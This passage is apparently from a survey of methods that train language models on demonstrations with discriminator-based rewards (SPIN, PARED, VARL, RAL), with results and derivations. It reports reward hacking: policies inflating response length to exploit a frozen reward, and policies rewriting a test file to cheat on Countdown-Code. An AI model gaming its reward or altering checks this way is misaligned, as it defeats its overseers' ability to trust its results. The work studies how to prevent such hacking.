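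Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, use a safer version of the ranking in a method called T-SPIN. They rank the latest policy's responses above only those of the initial model, where the difference in quality should be largest. In five rounds, T-SPIN raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on ten tests from 38.6% to 43.5%. Without the extra ranking, the average reached 41.8%, and SPIN peaked at 41.1%. More than half of T-SPIN's gain came from one instruction-following test, on which the model's score rose from 2.8% to 31.1%.

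T-SPIN also drops the reference model and uses $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ alone as the reward. Wang, Sun and colleagues did this because a high reward in SPIN doesn't mean the policy is likely to write the text. A demonstration can become a thousand times more likely and still be less likely than the policy's own response. They found such a mismatch between reward and probability in nearly half of their samples. But T-SPIN loses SPIN's stopping point. Once outputs match demonstrations, the main term of T-SPIN's loss is lowest for a policy that gives every possible text the same probability, and only the extra ranking and short training keep the policy from moving toward that uniform distribution.

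### Using the policy as a reward model

A developer who also wants a scorer can compute one from SPIN's policies. If $\beta$ stays the same across rounds, the rewards from successive rounds add up to $\beta\log(\pi_T/\pi_0)$, because the policies in between cancel, so only the first and last models are needed. In Sun and van der Schaar's experiments, a score of this form, computed from the SFT model and the initial model, selected responses slightly better than a trained classifier.

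Those candidates all came from the SFT model. The implicit reward looks weaker on texts from other writers. Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested their rewards on a public benchmark and found that a separate reward model outperformed SPIN's implicit reward. One reason may be that the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. A separate reward model processes the whole letter before scoring it, so it can learn to give two phrasings of the same advice similar scores. The implicit reward does so only if training has shifted the probabilities of both phrasings by the same amount, and training may never have affected the wording another model tends to use.

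Work on preference pairs also suggests that implicit rewards generalize less well. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes weaker generalization as a drawback of DPO's simpler training, and *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) makes the same criticism of DPO's reward. The HH-RLHF test provides some evidence to the contrary, since Li and colleagues' implicit method also gave unseen preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones, although the policy had written neither. However, both kinds of response came from the same collection as the demonstrations, so this was an easier test than ranking texts from unfamiliar sources.

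The implicit reward is also of limited use for further training. If a developer trains the original model on $\beta\log(\pi_T/\pi_0)$ with the same $\beta$, the optimum is $\pi_T$, which SPIN has already produced. A lower $\beta$ would exaggerate every change SPIN made, including the habit of opening with a disclaimer. For a different starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{new}}$, the optimum would be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{new}}\,\pi_T/\pi_0$, so it would receive the changes that SPIN made to the first model, whether or not it had the same faults.

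## PARED: a reward built from eight named features

PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), by Wiliński and colleagues, reduces each response to eight numbers and fits a discriminator to those numbers alone. This limits what the reward can depend on. A reward computed from a whole text, whether by a separate network or from a policy's own probabilities, can reflect any habit that distinguishes the demonstrator.

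### From a response to eight numbers

Gemma-3-27b-it, an open model from Google, produces the first two numbers by grading the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Its instructions keep the two grades separate. For example, a response that refuses to explain tax evasion and suggests legal tax planning should get 9 or 10 for harmlessness but only 1 or 2 for helpfulness, because it doesn't give the user what they asked for. Five more numbers come from a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates what share of a text belongs to each group. The eighth number is the response's length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

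The discriminator is a logistic regression,

$$D(z)=\sigma\big(w^{\top}P_2(z)+b\big),$$

where $z$ holds the eight features, $P_2(z)$ lists them together with their squares and pairwise products, $w$ has one weight for each of these 44 terms, and $b$ is a constant. The reward is $\log D$. The products allow one feature to change the effect of another, so extra length can count for more in a harmless response than in a harmful one. With only 44 weights, a developer can inspect them all. Those on helpfulness or length are easy to interpret, but the topics have numbers instead of names, so a large weight on the fourth topic means little until someone works out which words belong to it.

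If each of the 44 terms has the same average in the demonstrations and in the policy's responses, the best-fitting weights are all zero. "Kind regards" can affect the score only by adding a few tokens to the length and slightly shifting the topics. The reward also ignores any good quality that the features miss, so good advice to the student counts only as far as Gemma's helpfulness grade reflects it.

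Wiliński and colleagues say PARED needs no preference annotations for the task at hand, but Gemma's grades may depend on earlier ones. Google trained Gemma 3 partly with reward models fitted to human feedback, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). If the grades reflect the preferences of the people who gave that feedback, the demonstrations only determine how to weigh the grades against each other and against length and topic.

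The experiments test this weighting by requiring different answers for adults and children. GPT-5.1 answered each HH-RLHF prompt twice, once for adults, with instructions to help wherever it safely could, and once for children of about 9 to 13, with instructions to refuse when in doubt and suggest talking to a trusted adult. Each audience has its own discriminator, so harmlessness can weigh more for children. A single policy serves both audiences. Its prompt identifies them only as "Population: A" or "Population: B", so it has to learn from training how to answer each one.

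### Good at classifying, modest at selecting

Wiliński and colleagues first used the reward to choose among responses from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well each discriminator separated new demonstrations from the model's responses. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen response, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children.

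Selection worked less well. For each of 400 prompts per audience, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 candidates, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, compared the highest-scoring one with a random other candidate. Gemini judged every pair in both orders, and Wiliński and colleagues treated conflicting verdicts as ties and excluded them. The highest-scoring candidate won 58.2% of the remaining comparisons, whereas a selector that ranked candidates exactly as Gemini did would have won all of them. The win rate was 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults, where the 95% confidence interval included 50%.

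The gap arises because the classifier compares texts from two models, while selection compares responses from one. In a control test, Wiliński and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write both sets, one with the demonstration instructions and one with neutral instructions. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.88 when GPT-OSS-20B wrote the negatives. Much of the original separation therefore came from differences between the two models rather than from the behaviour that the instructions asked for, though some of those differences may still be in quality.

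The candidates were also too similar for selection to help much. Wiliński and colleagues varied the instructions for GPT-OSS-20B from firm to gentle and protective, but still found little diversity among the responses. All the instructions asked for one or two short paragraphs or a few bullet points, which left little room for variation in length.

### Training a policy on the reward

In the main experiment, Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 4,000 demonstrations, half for each audience, and refitted the discriminators during training. As a baseline, they also trained the policy on the plain average of Gemma's two grades, without a discriminator. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model, excluding ties.

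| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| Average grade | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| PARED | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| SFT, then average grade | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| SFT, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

When training started from the original model, PARED did no better than the average grade, so the weights learned from the demonstrations added nothing measurable. The weights did matter after SFT, when PARED improved the policy for both audiences and training on the average grade made it worse for both. PARED's lead over DPO is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap (83.0–88.2% and 78.9–84.7%) and Wiliński and colleagues did not compare the two policies directly.

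With only 500 demonstrations, SFT won 57.9% of comparisons and did worse than the original model on adult prompts. PARED won 64.6% when it started from the original model and 65.5% when it started from the SFT model. A small set of demonstrations may be enough to estimate 44 weights even when it is too small for SFT to work well, although much of the information comes from Gemma's grades.

PARED worked less well on Gemma 3 4B, a smaller relative of the model that supplies the grades. SFT alone left this policy level with its original version, at 50.1%, and PARED after SFT raised it to 61.8%, with most of the gain on child prompts. PARED without SFT reached only 51.7%. Training on the average grade after SFT reached 75.9%, so equal weights beat those learned from demonstrations on this policy. PARED may not have moved the policy far enough. In the run from the original Gemma model, the AUC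 barely changed, from 0.81 to 0.80, whereas for Qwen it fell from 0.83 to 0.68 as the policy's responses came to resemble the demonstrations.

Results were better on UltraFeedback, another public set of prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 4,000 demonstrations for a single general audience. Qwen won 56.1% of comparisons after SFT alone, 66.6% after SFT followed by PARED, and 71.7% after PARED alone. Doing SFT first therefore lowered the win rate here, though it helped on the earlier set of prompts.

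All these win rates depend on one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google made both the judge and the model that supplies the grades, so the two may favor similar answers. For child prompts, the judge is also instructed to prefer safer and more conservative answers, and GPT-5.1 had similar instructions when it wrote the demonstrations. The confidence intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, and a second training run or another judge could give different numbers.

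GPT-5.1 wrote all the demonstrations, following one fixed set of instructions per audience, so they are probably more uniform than demonstrations by many human writers would be. If human demonstrators disagreed about when to refuse, the discriminator would learn a weighting that matched their average but might not match any individual demonstrator.

### How length took over a frozen reward

Wiliński and colleagues repeated the run from the SFT model with a frozen reward. In the frozen discriminators, the weight on length was +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, and the weights on squared length were +2.75 and +0.88. The products of length with other features also affect the logit. Ignoring topics, if a response to an adult is graded 8 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness, lengthening it from 574 to 1,480 tokens without changing either grade raises the discriminator's logit by 2.8. That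 would raise a $D$ of 0.5 to 0.94.

The policy's average length rose by this amount, from 574 tokens in the first 50 training steps to 1,480 in the last 50, compared with an average of 532 for the demonstrations. The AUC fell to 0.076, meaning that the frozen reward scored a random demonstration above a random policy response only about 8% of the time. But in the judge's comparisons with the original model, the policy won only 58.1%, while the SFT model it had started from won 79.0%. Training on the frozen reward had therefore removed most of the benefit of SFT.

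The positive weights are odd at first sight, because the policy's responses were already slightly longer than the demonstrations early in training. One possible explanation is that the demonstrations varied more in length. Suppose the lengths $\ell$ of both kinds of text follow bell curves, with standard deviations $s_{\mathrm{demo}}$ and $s_{\mathrm{model}}$. The log ratio that the discriminator estimates then contains the term

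$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{s_{\mathrm{model}}^2}-\frac{1}{s_{\mathrm{demo}}^2}\right)\ell^2,$$

which is positive if the demonstrations are more spread out. Very long responses then look like demonstrations whatever the two averages are. The fitted formula also extends to lengths for which the discriminator had few examples, and a policy in training can move there.

With refitting, the policy's long responses become negative samples, so length no longer marks a response as a demonstration. In an otherwise identical run with a refitted reward, average length rose only to 648 tokens and the AUC stayed near 0.54. This policy won 85.8% of comparisons with the original model and 84.2% of comparisons with the policy trained on the frozen reward. The judge may slightly favor longer answers, but length alone can't explain the second result, because the frozen-reward policy's responses were more than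 twice as long.

The failure needed both the SFT starting point and the length feature. When training started from the original Qwen model, the frozen reward did not cause a similar growth in length, and a direct comparison between the frozen and refitted versions was inconclusive. Wiliński and colleagues also removed length and kept the other seven features:

| Features | Starting model | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
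|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length | SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Without length, refitting adds only about one percentage point. Removing length also seems to have improved the result when training started from the original model, from 72.1% to 84.6% with refitting. The judge scored the two halves of the table in separate batches, but an SFT model included in both got 57.9% and 58.0%, so the batches probably don't explain a gap this large. Removing a feature is simpler than refitting, but a developer has to know which feature the policy will exploit. In this case, a developer could have seen the risk in the weights before training began.

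### A refitted reward that keeps some of its past

In every refit, PARED gives half the weight to the initial data, so half the negatives by weight still represent the starting policy. The other half goes to policy responses from the last 30 steps and their matching demonstrations, with more weight on recent responses.

The policy can therefore still be rewarded for improving after it catches up with the demonstrator. In the example of the letter to the professor, the SFT model gave good advice 65% of the time and the demonstrator 80%. If the discriminator used only the newest outputs as negatives, the reward for good advice would be zero once the policy reached 80%. With half the negatives from the SFT model, 72.5% of the negatives contain good advice at that point, and good advice still scores 0.42 higher than bad. The advantage disappears only when the policy reaches 95%. Length works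 differently. The SFT model's responses were already about as long as the demonstrations, so any large increase in the policy's response length makes the average negative longer than a demonstration.

The same mechanism could explain why the policy improved while becoming less like the demonstrations. PARED raised the SFT model's win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%, but a standard measure of the distance between the policy's features and the demonstrations' features roughly tripled, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. This would be hard to understand if the reward measured only current resemblance. Part of the distance comes from the remaining growth in length.

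### Refitting a discriminator on whole texts

A frozen reward can fail in the same way without hand-picked features. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 chat prompts as demonstrations for Qwen and Llama models. Their discriminator is a language model the same size as the policy. It takes whole texts as input and is trained with the pairwise loss. In one version, they trained it on the SFT model's outputs and then froze it. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When they updated the discriminator at every step, they saw no such failure over thousands of steps.

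However, updating did not keep responses at the demonstrator's length. On the main test set, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 345 tokens before training and 414 after it, while GPT-5-Chat averaged 329. The trained policies wrote longer responses than GPT-5-Chat in all 20 combinations of model and test set. Chi and colleagues also chose which saved version of each policy to report partly by whether its responses were an acceptable length, so their final results are weak evidence of how often length drifted during training.

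The updated discriminator also works best when SFT comes first and the discriminator has had its own initial training. Chi and colleagues measured quality with GPT-4o, on a scale where 50 means parity with GPT-4o's own answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 49.2 after SFT alone and 50.8 after their full method. Without SFT first, it scored 49.7, because the discriminator could tell the two sources apart too easily. With SFT but an initially untrained discriminator, it scored 49.0, slightly worse than with SFT alone.

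Refitting on the newest outputs can also make the reward unstable. Damani and colleagues found that a refitted discriminator that took whole stories as input relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. A discriminator that sees only recent outputs may stop penalizing a fault that the policy has dropped, and the fault can then return.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by taking half of each discriminator batch from pairs saved over roughly the last 16 steps. Suppose the demonstrator gives good advice 80% of the time, the newest policy 20%, and recent versions 50%. Good advice scores 2.77 higher than bad if all the negatives are new outputs, but 2.01 higher if half come from recent versions. The reward therefore reacts less to one unusual batch. In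 tests with two policies and three judge models, this raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over Chi and colleagues' method. In a single pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy on new outputs fell below chance once during training instead of six times.

Refitting may be unnecessary if the policy never optimizes a separate reward. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saved one set of responses from the original model, ran SFT, and then applied DPO with GPT-5-Chat's responses as winners and the saved ones as losers. The policies matched or beat Chi and colleagues' published scores in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, with about a tenth of the training time. Replacing the saved responses with newer ones partway through made the results worse, the opposite of what happened with SPIN. DPO on saved responses gives the policy less opportunity to exploit errors in a reward,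 because training never scores the policy's new responses. The method relies on the original model's responses being clearly worse than the demonstrations, so it is meant for small models learning from a much stronger one.

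## VARL: a detector of machine-written text as part of the reward

In the methods described so far, the whole reward came from the contrast between demonstrations and model outputs. In VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), by Damani and colleagues, that contrast supplies only part of the reward. A verifier checks whether a response is correct, and a discriminator estimates how likely it is to be a demonstration. A bug fix, for example, earns a high reward only if it passes its unit tests and looks like a programmer's patch.

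### How the reward works

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward is

$$R(x,y)=v(x,y)\,D(x,m(y)).$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the response passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, $D$ is the discriminator's probability, and $m$ is a feature map that converts the response into the discriminator's input. For programs, $m$ deletes the reasoning that the policy writes before its code. The human fixes come without reasoning, so the discriminator could otherwise identify the policy's programs by the reasoning alone. For stories, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite replaces the text with a short description of its plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. Training on these descriptions instead of whole stories avoided swings in length, and the policy passed the verifier more often.

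The discriminator is a copy of the starting model with a classification layer on top, and Damani and colleagues refit it throughout training. As negative samples, they use only policy outputs that pass the verifier. A failed response earns zero whatever its discriminator score, so the discriminator doesn't need to learn to recognize failures. If both classes contain only correct programs, correctness cancels out of the log ratio, which then reflects only how people and the policy write correct programs differently.

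VARL also pauses the discriminator's updates whenever its accuracy on the newest outputs reaches 80%. A discriminator that recognized every policy output would score them all close to zero, and GRPO would have almost no differences to learn from. Half of the discriminator's negative examples come from recent outputs and half from a random sample of all earlier outputs that passed, so that it still catches old faults if they return.

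### Why the reward is a probability and not a logit

Earlier methods used the logit or $\log D$ as the reward. Multiplying either by a verifier's verdict can give a correct response a lower reward than an incorrect one. The table compares these two rewards with the one VARL uses and two alternatives that Damani and colleagues considered.

| Discriminator's part of the reward | Correct, $D=0.99$ | Correct, $D=0.9$ | Correct, $D=0.2$ | Failed |
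|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Logit | 4.60 | 2.20 | −1.39 | 0 |
| $\log D$ | −0.01 | −0.11 | −1.61 | 0 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 4.61 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 0 |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | 9.95 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

With the logit, a policy whose correct fixes look machine-written would get a higher reward for submitting broken programs, which score zero. The same problem appears on average, because the expected reward is the pass rate times the mean score of the passing responses. For an ideal discriminator, the mean logit is minus the KL divergence between policy and demonstrator, which is never positive, so a higher pass rate can only lower the expected reward or leave it unchanged.

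The last two rows avoid negative rewards but have no upper limit, so one response that the discriminator is very sure about can dominate an update. The probability $D$ stays between 0 and 1. If $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ are the shares of demonstrations and of passing policy outputs with features $z$, the mean score under an ideal discriminator is

$$\sum_z \frac{p(z)\,q(z)}{p(z)+q(z)}=\frac12-\frac14\sum_z\frac{(p(z)-q(z))^2}{p(z)+q(z)}.$$

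The sum on the right is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they don't overlap. The mean score therefore reaches its maximum of one half when the policy's correct responses have the same features as the demonstrations.

### Three experiments

Damani and colleagues used VARL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to fix bugs in 22,000 Python programs from coding competitions, each with a human fix. Its accuracy on 500 test programs rose from 50% to 65%. Reinforcement learning on the unit tests alone reached about the same accuracy, but the resulting model tended to rewrite programs from scratch despite an instruction in the prompt not to. VARL's fixes inserted and deleted about as many tokens as the human ones. SFT also produced small edits, but they were often wrong.

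The second task was writing fiction, with 25,000 highly rated stories from Reddit as demonstrations. No program can verify a story, so Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite compared each of the policy's stories with a human one, and the policy's story passed if it won. GPT-5.5 judged the final results with a different prompt. The win rate of a Llama-3.1-8B policy against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, where 50% would mean parity.

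Training on Gemini's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate, so the gain can't be attributed to the discriminator. The discriminator did keep the stories varied. Without it, more than half of the policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten. It was also not purely a detector of machine-written text, because Gemini's descriptions include opinions on how well structured and original each story is.

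The third task, Countdown-Code, has a deliberately flawed verifier. The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, but it returns the test file along with its solution, so it can cheat by rewriting the test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, so here the discriminator had to tell one model's outputs from another's. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training with a test that the policy couldn't alter. The policy trained with VARL cheated in 1% of its outputs. Policies trained on the flawed test alone cheated in more than 96% under each of the three KL penalties that Damani and colleagues applied.

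Multiplying the two rewards was essential in this task because it pushes the reward for a cheat that the discriminator recognizes towards zero. Adding them would still give the cheat the full point for passing.

The policy cheats somewhat less than theory predicts, given that 10% of the demonstrations cheat too. Suppose an ideal discriminator checks only for cheating. When half of the policy's passing outputs cheat, the discriminator gives a cheat a score of $0.1/(0.1+0.5)=0.17$ and an honest solution $0.9/(0.9+0.5)=0.64$. When only 2% cheat, a cheat scores 0.83 and an honest solution 0.48, which would push cheating back up towards 10%. Perhaps the policy had almost stopped producing cheats by then, or its cheats looked different from o4-mini's. Either way, the protection against cheating depends on mostly honest demonstrators.

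*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) had already used a discriminator in this way for a model that plays chords to a live melody. When the reward was for harmony alone, the model repeated a few safe chords. Adding the discriminator's reward made the accompaniment more varied, and a study with 12 expert musicians supported the result.

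### What the discriminator missed on its own

Damani and colleagues also trained policies on the discriminator's probability alone. The bug-fixing policy learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its accuracy didn't improve. The Countdown-Code policy rarely cheated but barely got better at arithmetic. The features of the story-writing policy's stories stayed close to those of human ones, but the stories won only slightly more comparisons.

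For bug fixing, an ideal discriminator would have been a good reward because it would have worked as a verifier. If every human fix passes its tests, a failing program never appears among the demonstrations and should score zero. The trained discriminator fell short of this ideal, even though its negatives in this run included the policy's failures, which were the examples it needed. This differs from the earlier example of the letter to the professor, where even a perfect classifier overvalued the sign-off.

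The discriminator probably learned edit size rather than correctness because edit size is easier to detect. Comparing two programs is enough to see how much was changed. To tell whether an unfamiliar program is correct, the discriminator would have to understand the problem and find the bug, and it started as a copy of a model that did this about half the time. A larger judge that reasons before scoring might do better. Judging advice to a student is probably more like judging correctness than measuring edit size, so a small discriminator trained on letters could fail in the same way, and without a verifier nobody would notice from the training curves.

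### Reward models and judges that respond to authorship

Preference reward models can also separate human from model text, but they tend to score model text higher. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) used an existing reward model's score to pick out stories by GPT-4, with an AUC of 0.93. They attribute GPT-4's higher scores to developers training chat models to maximize rewards of this kind. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) computes an implicit reward from a chat model and its base model, and also treats a high score as a sign of machine authorship.

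In fiction, the evidence suggests that reward models favor model text even when it is not better. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models and judges could pick the best of four stories. The best existing one, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, and four specialized reward models did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy was lower when one story was human and the other three came from models. The human story always counted as the right answer in those cases, so a few of the mistakes may have been defensible choices.

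Comparing models with human readers gives a cleaner measure of the preference for model-written text. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product. Żatuchin (2026) re-analyzed the experiments in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and reports that five models picked GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people picked it 36% of the time. The models showed no detectable extra preference for their own writing (the estimate was 1.9 percentage points, with an upper bound of about 4). Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, but the counts are public. If models share this preference, replacing one company's judge model with another's won't remove it.

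Other results are weaker or conflict with these. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor responses from the model family they were built on. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) paired human-written web documents with a model's rewrites and found no strong bias in a judge that rated their relevance to a search. Relevance depends mostly on facts, which a rewrite preserves, while an advertisement has to persuade. A bias towards model text also doesn't override a large quality gap. GPT-5.5 preferred the human story 98% of the time before VARL training.

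### Which cues give the author away

A feature map helps only if it removes the cues that reveal authorship, and those cues occur at every level of a text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models had written a response, and it was right 97.1% of the time. With four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3%. It fell only to 93.0% when the prompt limited responses to one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when the prompt banned formatting. Shuffling the words made little difference, so much of the signal is in the vocabulary alone. But accuracy stayed above 90% even after another model rephrased or translated the responses, and above chance after it summarized them.

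In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate human from model stories without using style. They described 61,608 stories by people and five models using only 257 features of plot, character, time and perspective. The classifier achieved an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 93.2%. Matching the stories for length didn't change the result. Narrators explained the theme in 77% of model stories and 52% of human stories. Models conveyed emotion through bodily sensations in 81% of their stories, compared with 38% for people. People also used more subplots and flashbacks.

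The descriptions that VARL's discriminator receives therefore hide a story's length and wording but probably not its author. Because of this, the policy can no longer pass as human just by adjusting the length and has to write a different kind of plot. Developers can test whether a map hides a particular cue, such as the length of the original, by training a second classifier to predict that cue from the map's output. If the classifier succeeds, the map hasn't hidden the cue.

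A map can also delete too much, because the discriminator can't penalize anything the policy writes in the deleted part. In bug fixing, for example, the discriminator put no pressure on the policy's reasoning. In Countdown-Code, Damani and colleagues kept both the solution file and the test file. If they had kept only the solution, the discriminator's input would not have included the altered test.

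### Telling detection from judgement

Accuracy at telling human text from machine text can't show whether a reward model recognizes quality or authorship. To test this, a developer could use pairs in which the person's answer is worse, such as a rude letter by a person and a helpful one by a model, or a faulty human program and a model's working fix. A reward model that detects only authorship would choose the human text every time. The data behind VARL's bug-fixing task already contain thousands of faulty human programs.

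A reward model may also choose a poor human answer because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) addresses this problem for judges suspected of favouring themselves by comparing a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for wrong answers by a similarly capable model. According to Żatuchin, only about half of the previously reported cases of self-preference remained after this comparison. The equivalent here is to score a poor human letter against an equally poor model letter for the same prompt, so that any consistent gap is due to authorship.

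Rewriting both answers in the same style gives further evidence. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 did this to two models' answers before the models judged them. The models' preference for their own answers shrank but didn't disappear. With a humorous style, it fell to 1.2% and 5.9%. If a reward model still picks the better letter after such rewriting, with length held equal, it is not relying on sign-offs or formatting. It could still be relying on authorship, since Sun and colleagues' classifier recognized rewritten texts too. The matched pairs therefore need to include some in which the person's answer is worse.

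Testing a reward model on new prompts does little to show that it has learned about quality rather than authorship. Sun and colleagues' classifiers, trained on one collection of prompts, identified the author on other collections 88% to 99% of the time. The test has to use an author whose texts were not in the reward model's training data, and even comparing a new person with a new model is not enough. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their reward model on answers by people and ChatGPT, and it detected text by Claude 3 Opus with an average AUC of 0.99. Both answers should therefore come from the same unseen author, one good and one poor. A detector can't use authorship to separate them, but a reward model that has learned about quality can still rank them.

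The same principle can improve the training data. Xia and colleagues found that a reward model trained to compare human stories with model stories converged quickly but performed poorly, which they attributed to surface differences and the wide gap in quality. They then built more closely matched pairs. In some, a model rewrote a human story but changed only one aspect, such as the ending. In others, two models continued the same opening and only one had access to the human continuation, so both texts were machine-written. Training on about 100,000 pairs raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on their benchmark from 53.5% to 75.0%. More than half of those pairs were made in a more ordinary way, by having a model choose between two generated stories, so the matched pairs may account for only part of the gain.

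### When human-likeness is the aim

In some tasks, a cue to authorship also affects quality. Many readers would consider it a fault for a narrator to explain the moral of a story, and a discriminator would penalize this as a critic would. The discriminator can also correct monotony, which no judge of single stories could detect. One ominous story may be excellent, but a policy that writes them half the time has become monotonous. If 50% of the policy's stories and 10% of people's stories are ominous, the scores are the same as in the cheating example, 0.17 for an ominous story and 0.64 for any other. The penalty disappears once the policy writes ominous stories only as often as people do.

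Human writing can also guide a policy without a detector. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,388 human short stories. For each prompt, the policy wrote five stories, and a language model scored these and the human story on the same detailed rubric. Training made the human story more likely if it scored above the policy's average and less likely if it scored below, so a story wasn't rewarded just for being written by a human. The rubric lists several typical faults of machine fiction, including stock phrases and predictable plots. In a blinded test, human readers preferred the trained model to the original and rated it about as highly as a model three times its size. Someone has to specify what good fiction is, and because the method scores stories one at a time, it doesn't directly reward variety.

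Sounding human and pleasing readers are different goals, even in fiction. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators working in nine languages identified the source of a text 87.6% of the time. They didn't always prefer the human text, especially when they couldn't tell which text was human. A developer who rewards human-likeness still has to ask readers whether the writing has improved.

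## Reinforced adversarial learning: a large judge trained alongside the policy

When VARL's discriminator was the only source of reward for bug fixing, the policy learned to make human-looking edits but not correct ones. Bou and colleagues ask whether a discriminator can learn to detect more than such surface features if it is large enough and trained for long enough. Their method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), uses no verifier and takes its whole reward from a second language model, the judge, which learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers.

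### How the loop works

The policy writes several answers to a prompt, reasoning before each one. The judge receives the prompt and one answer, without the reasoning, and outputs a single token: A for a demonstration or B for a model's answer. The probability of A is the answer's reward in GRPO. The judge then trains on the same answers and their matching demonstrations with the ordinary classification loss. Answers in the wrong format receive zero reward. The judge never trains on them, because leaked reasoning would reveal that an answer came from the policy.

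As in bug fixing, an ideal judge would work as a verifier if every demonstration were correct. If a question has only one right answer and the policy gives it with probability $q$, the ideal judge scores that answer $1/(1+q)$ and any wrong answer zero. The right answer's score falls from 0.83 when $q$ is 20% to 0.51 when $q$ is 95%, but it always stays above zero. A real judge has to approximate this without writing out any steps. Some checks are still easy. For example, the product of 4,817 and 2,936 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42.

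Like Damani and colleagues, Bou and colleagues skip the judge's update when the judge is too accurate, but they measure accuracy with a running average. The limit is 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks, and they cap the number of consecutive skips so that the judge still trains occasionally. The rule can also pause an ideal judge. The one in the example is right $1-q/2$ of the time, so a limit of 75% would pause it whenever the policy solves fewer than half the problems. Pausing does little harm there, because a correct answer stays correct however the policy changes.

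Training on the hardest task, writing grant abstracts, uses two more stabilizers. A third of each judge batch consists of policy outputs from the last 500 steps and their demonstrations. The rewards come from a copy of the judge with averaged weights. Each update moves these weights only 0.5% of the way towards the newest ones, so closing half of any gap takes about 140 updates. The reward therefore changes gradually, but the policy has longer to exploit a mistake that the newest judge no longer makes.

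### Three tasks with the verifier withheld

To find out whether the judge learns about correctness, Bou and colleagues chose three tasks that a program can check and used the program only for evaluation. In the first, the policy multiplies two four-digit numbers. The second is Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task with an editable test file. In the third, the policy reads a molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as text, and gives its chemical formula. Ethanol is CCO in SMILES and C2H6O as a formula, so the policy has to work out the hydrogen atoms that the SMILES text omits.

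All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The policies had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the smaller judge in each column is the same size as the policy.

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Verifier | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| Verifier times judge | 92.5% | 85.4% | 77.6% |
| RAL, smaller judge | 86.1% (0.6B) | 71.8% (1.7B) | 77.3% (8B) |
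| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% (4B) | 87.8% (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |

With a large enough judge, the policy did about as well as with the verifier on the first two tasks and better on the third. Judge capacity mattered most on Countdown-Code, where training with smaller judges stalled or made the policy worse. Larger judges' scores also tracked the size of an error more closely, so nearly correct answers tended to score higher than answers that were far off.

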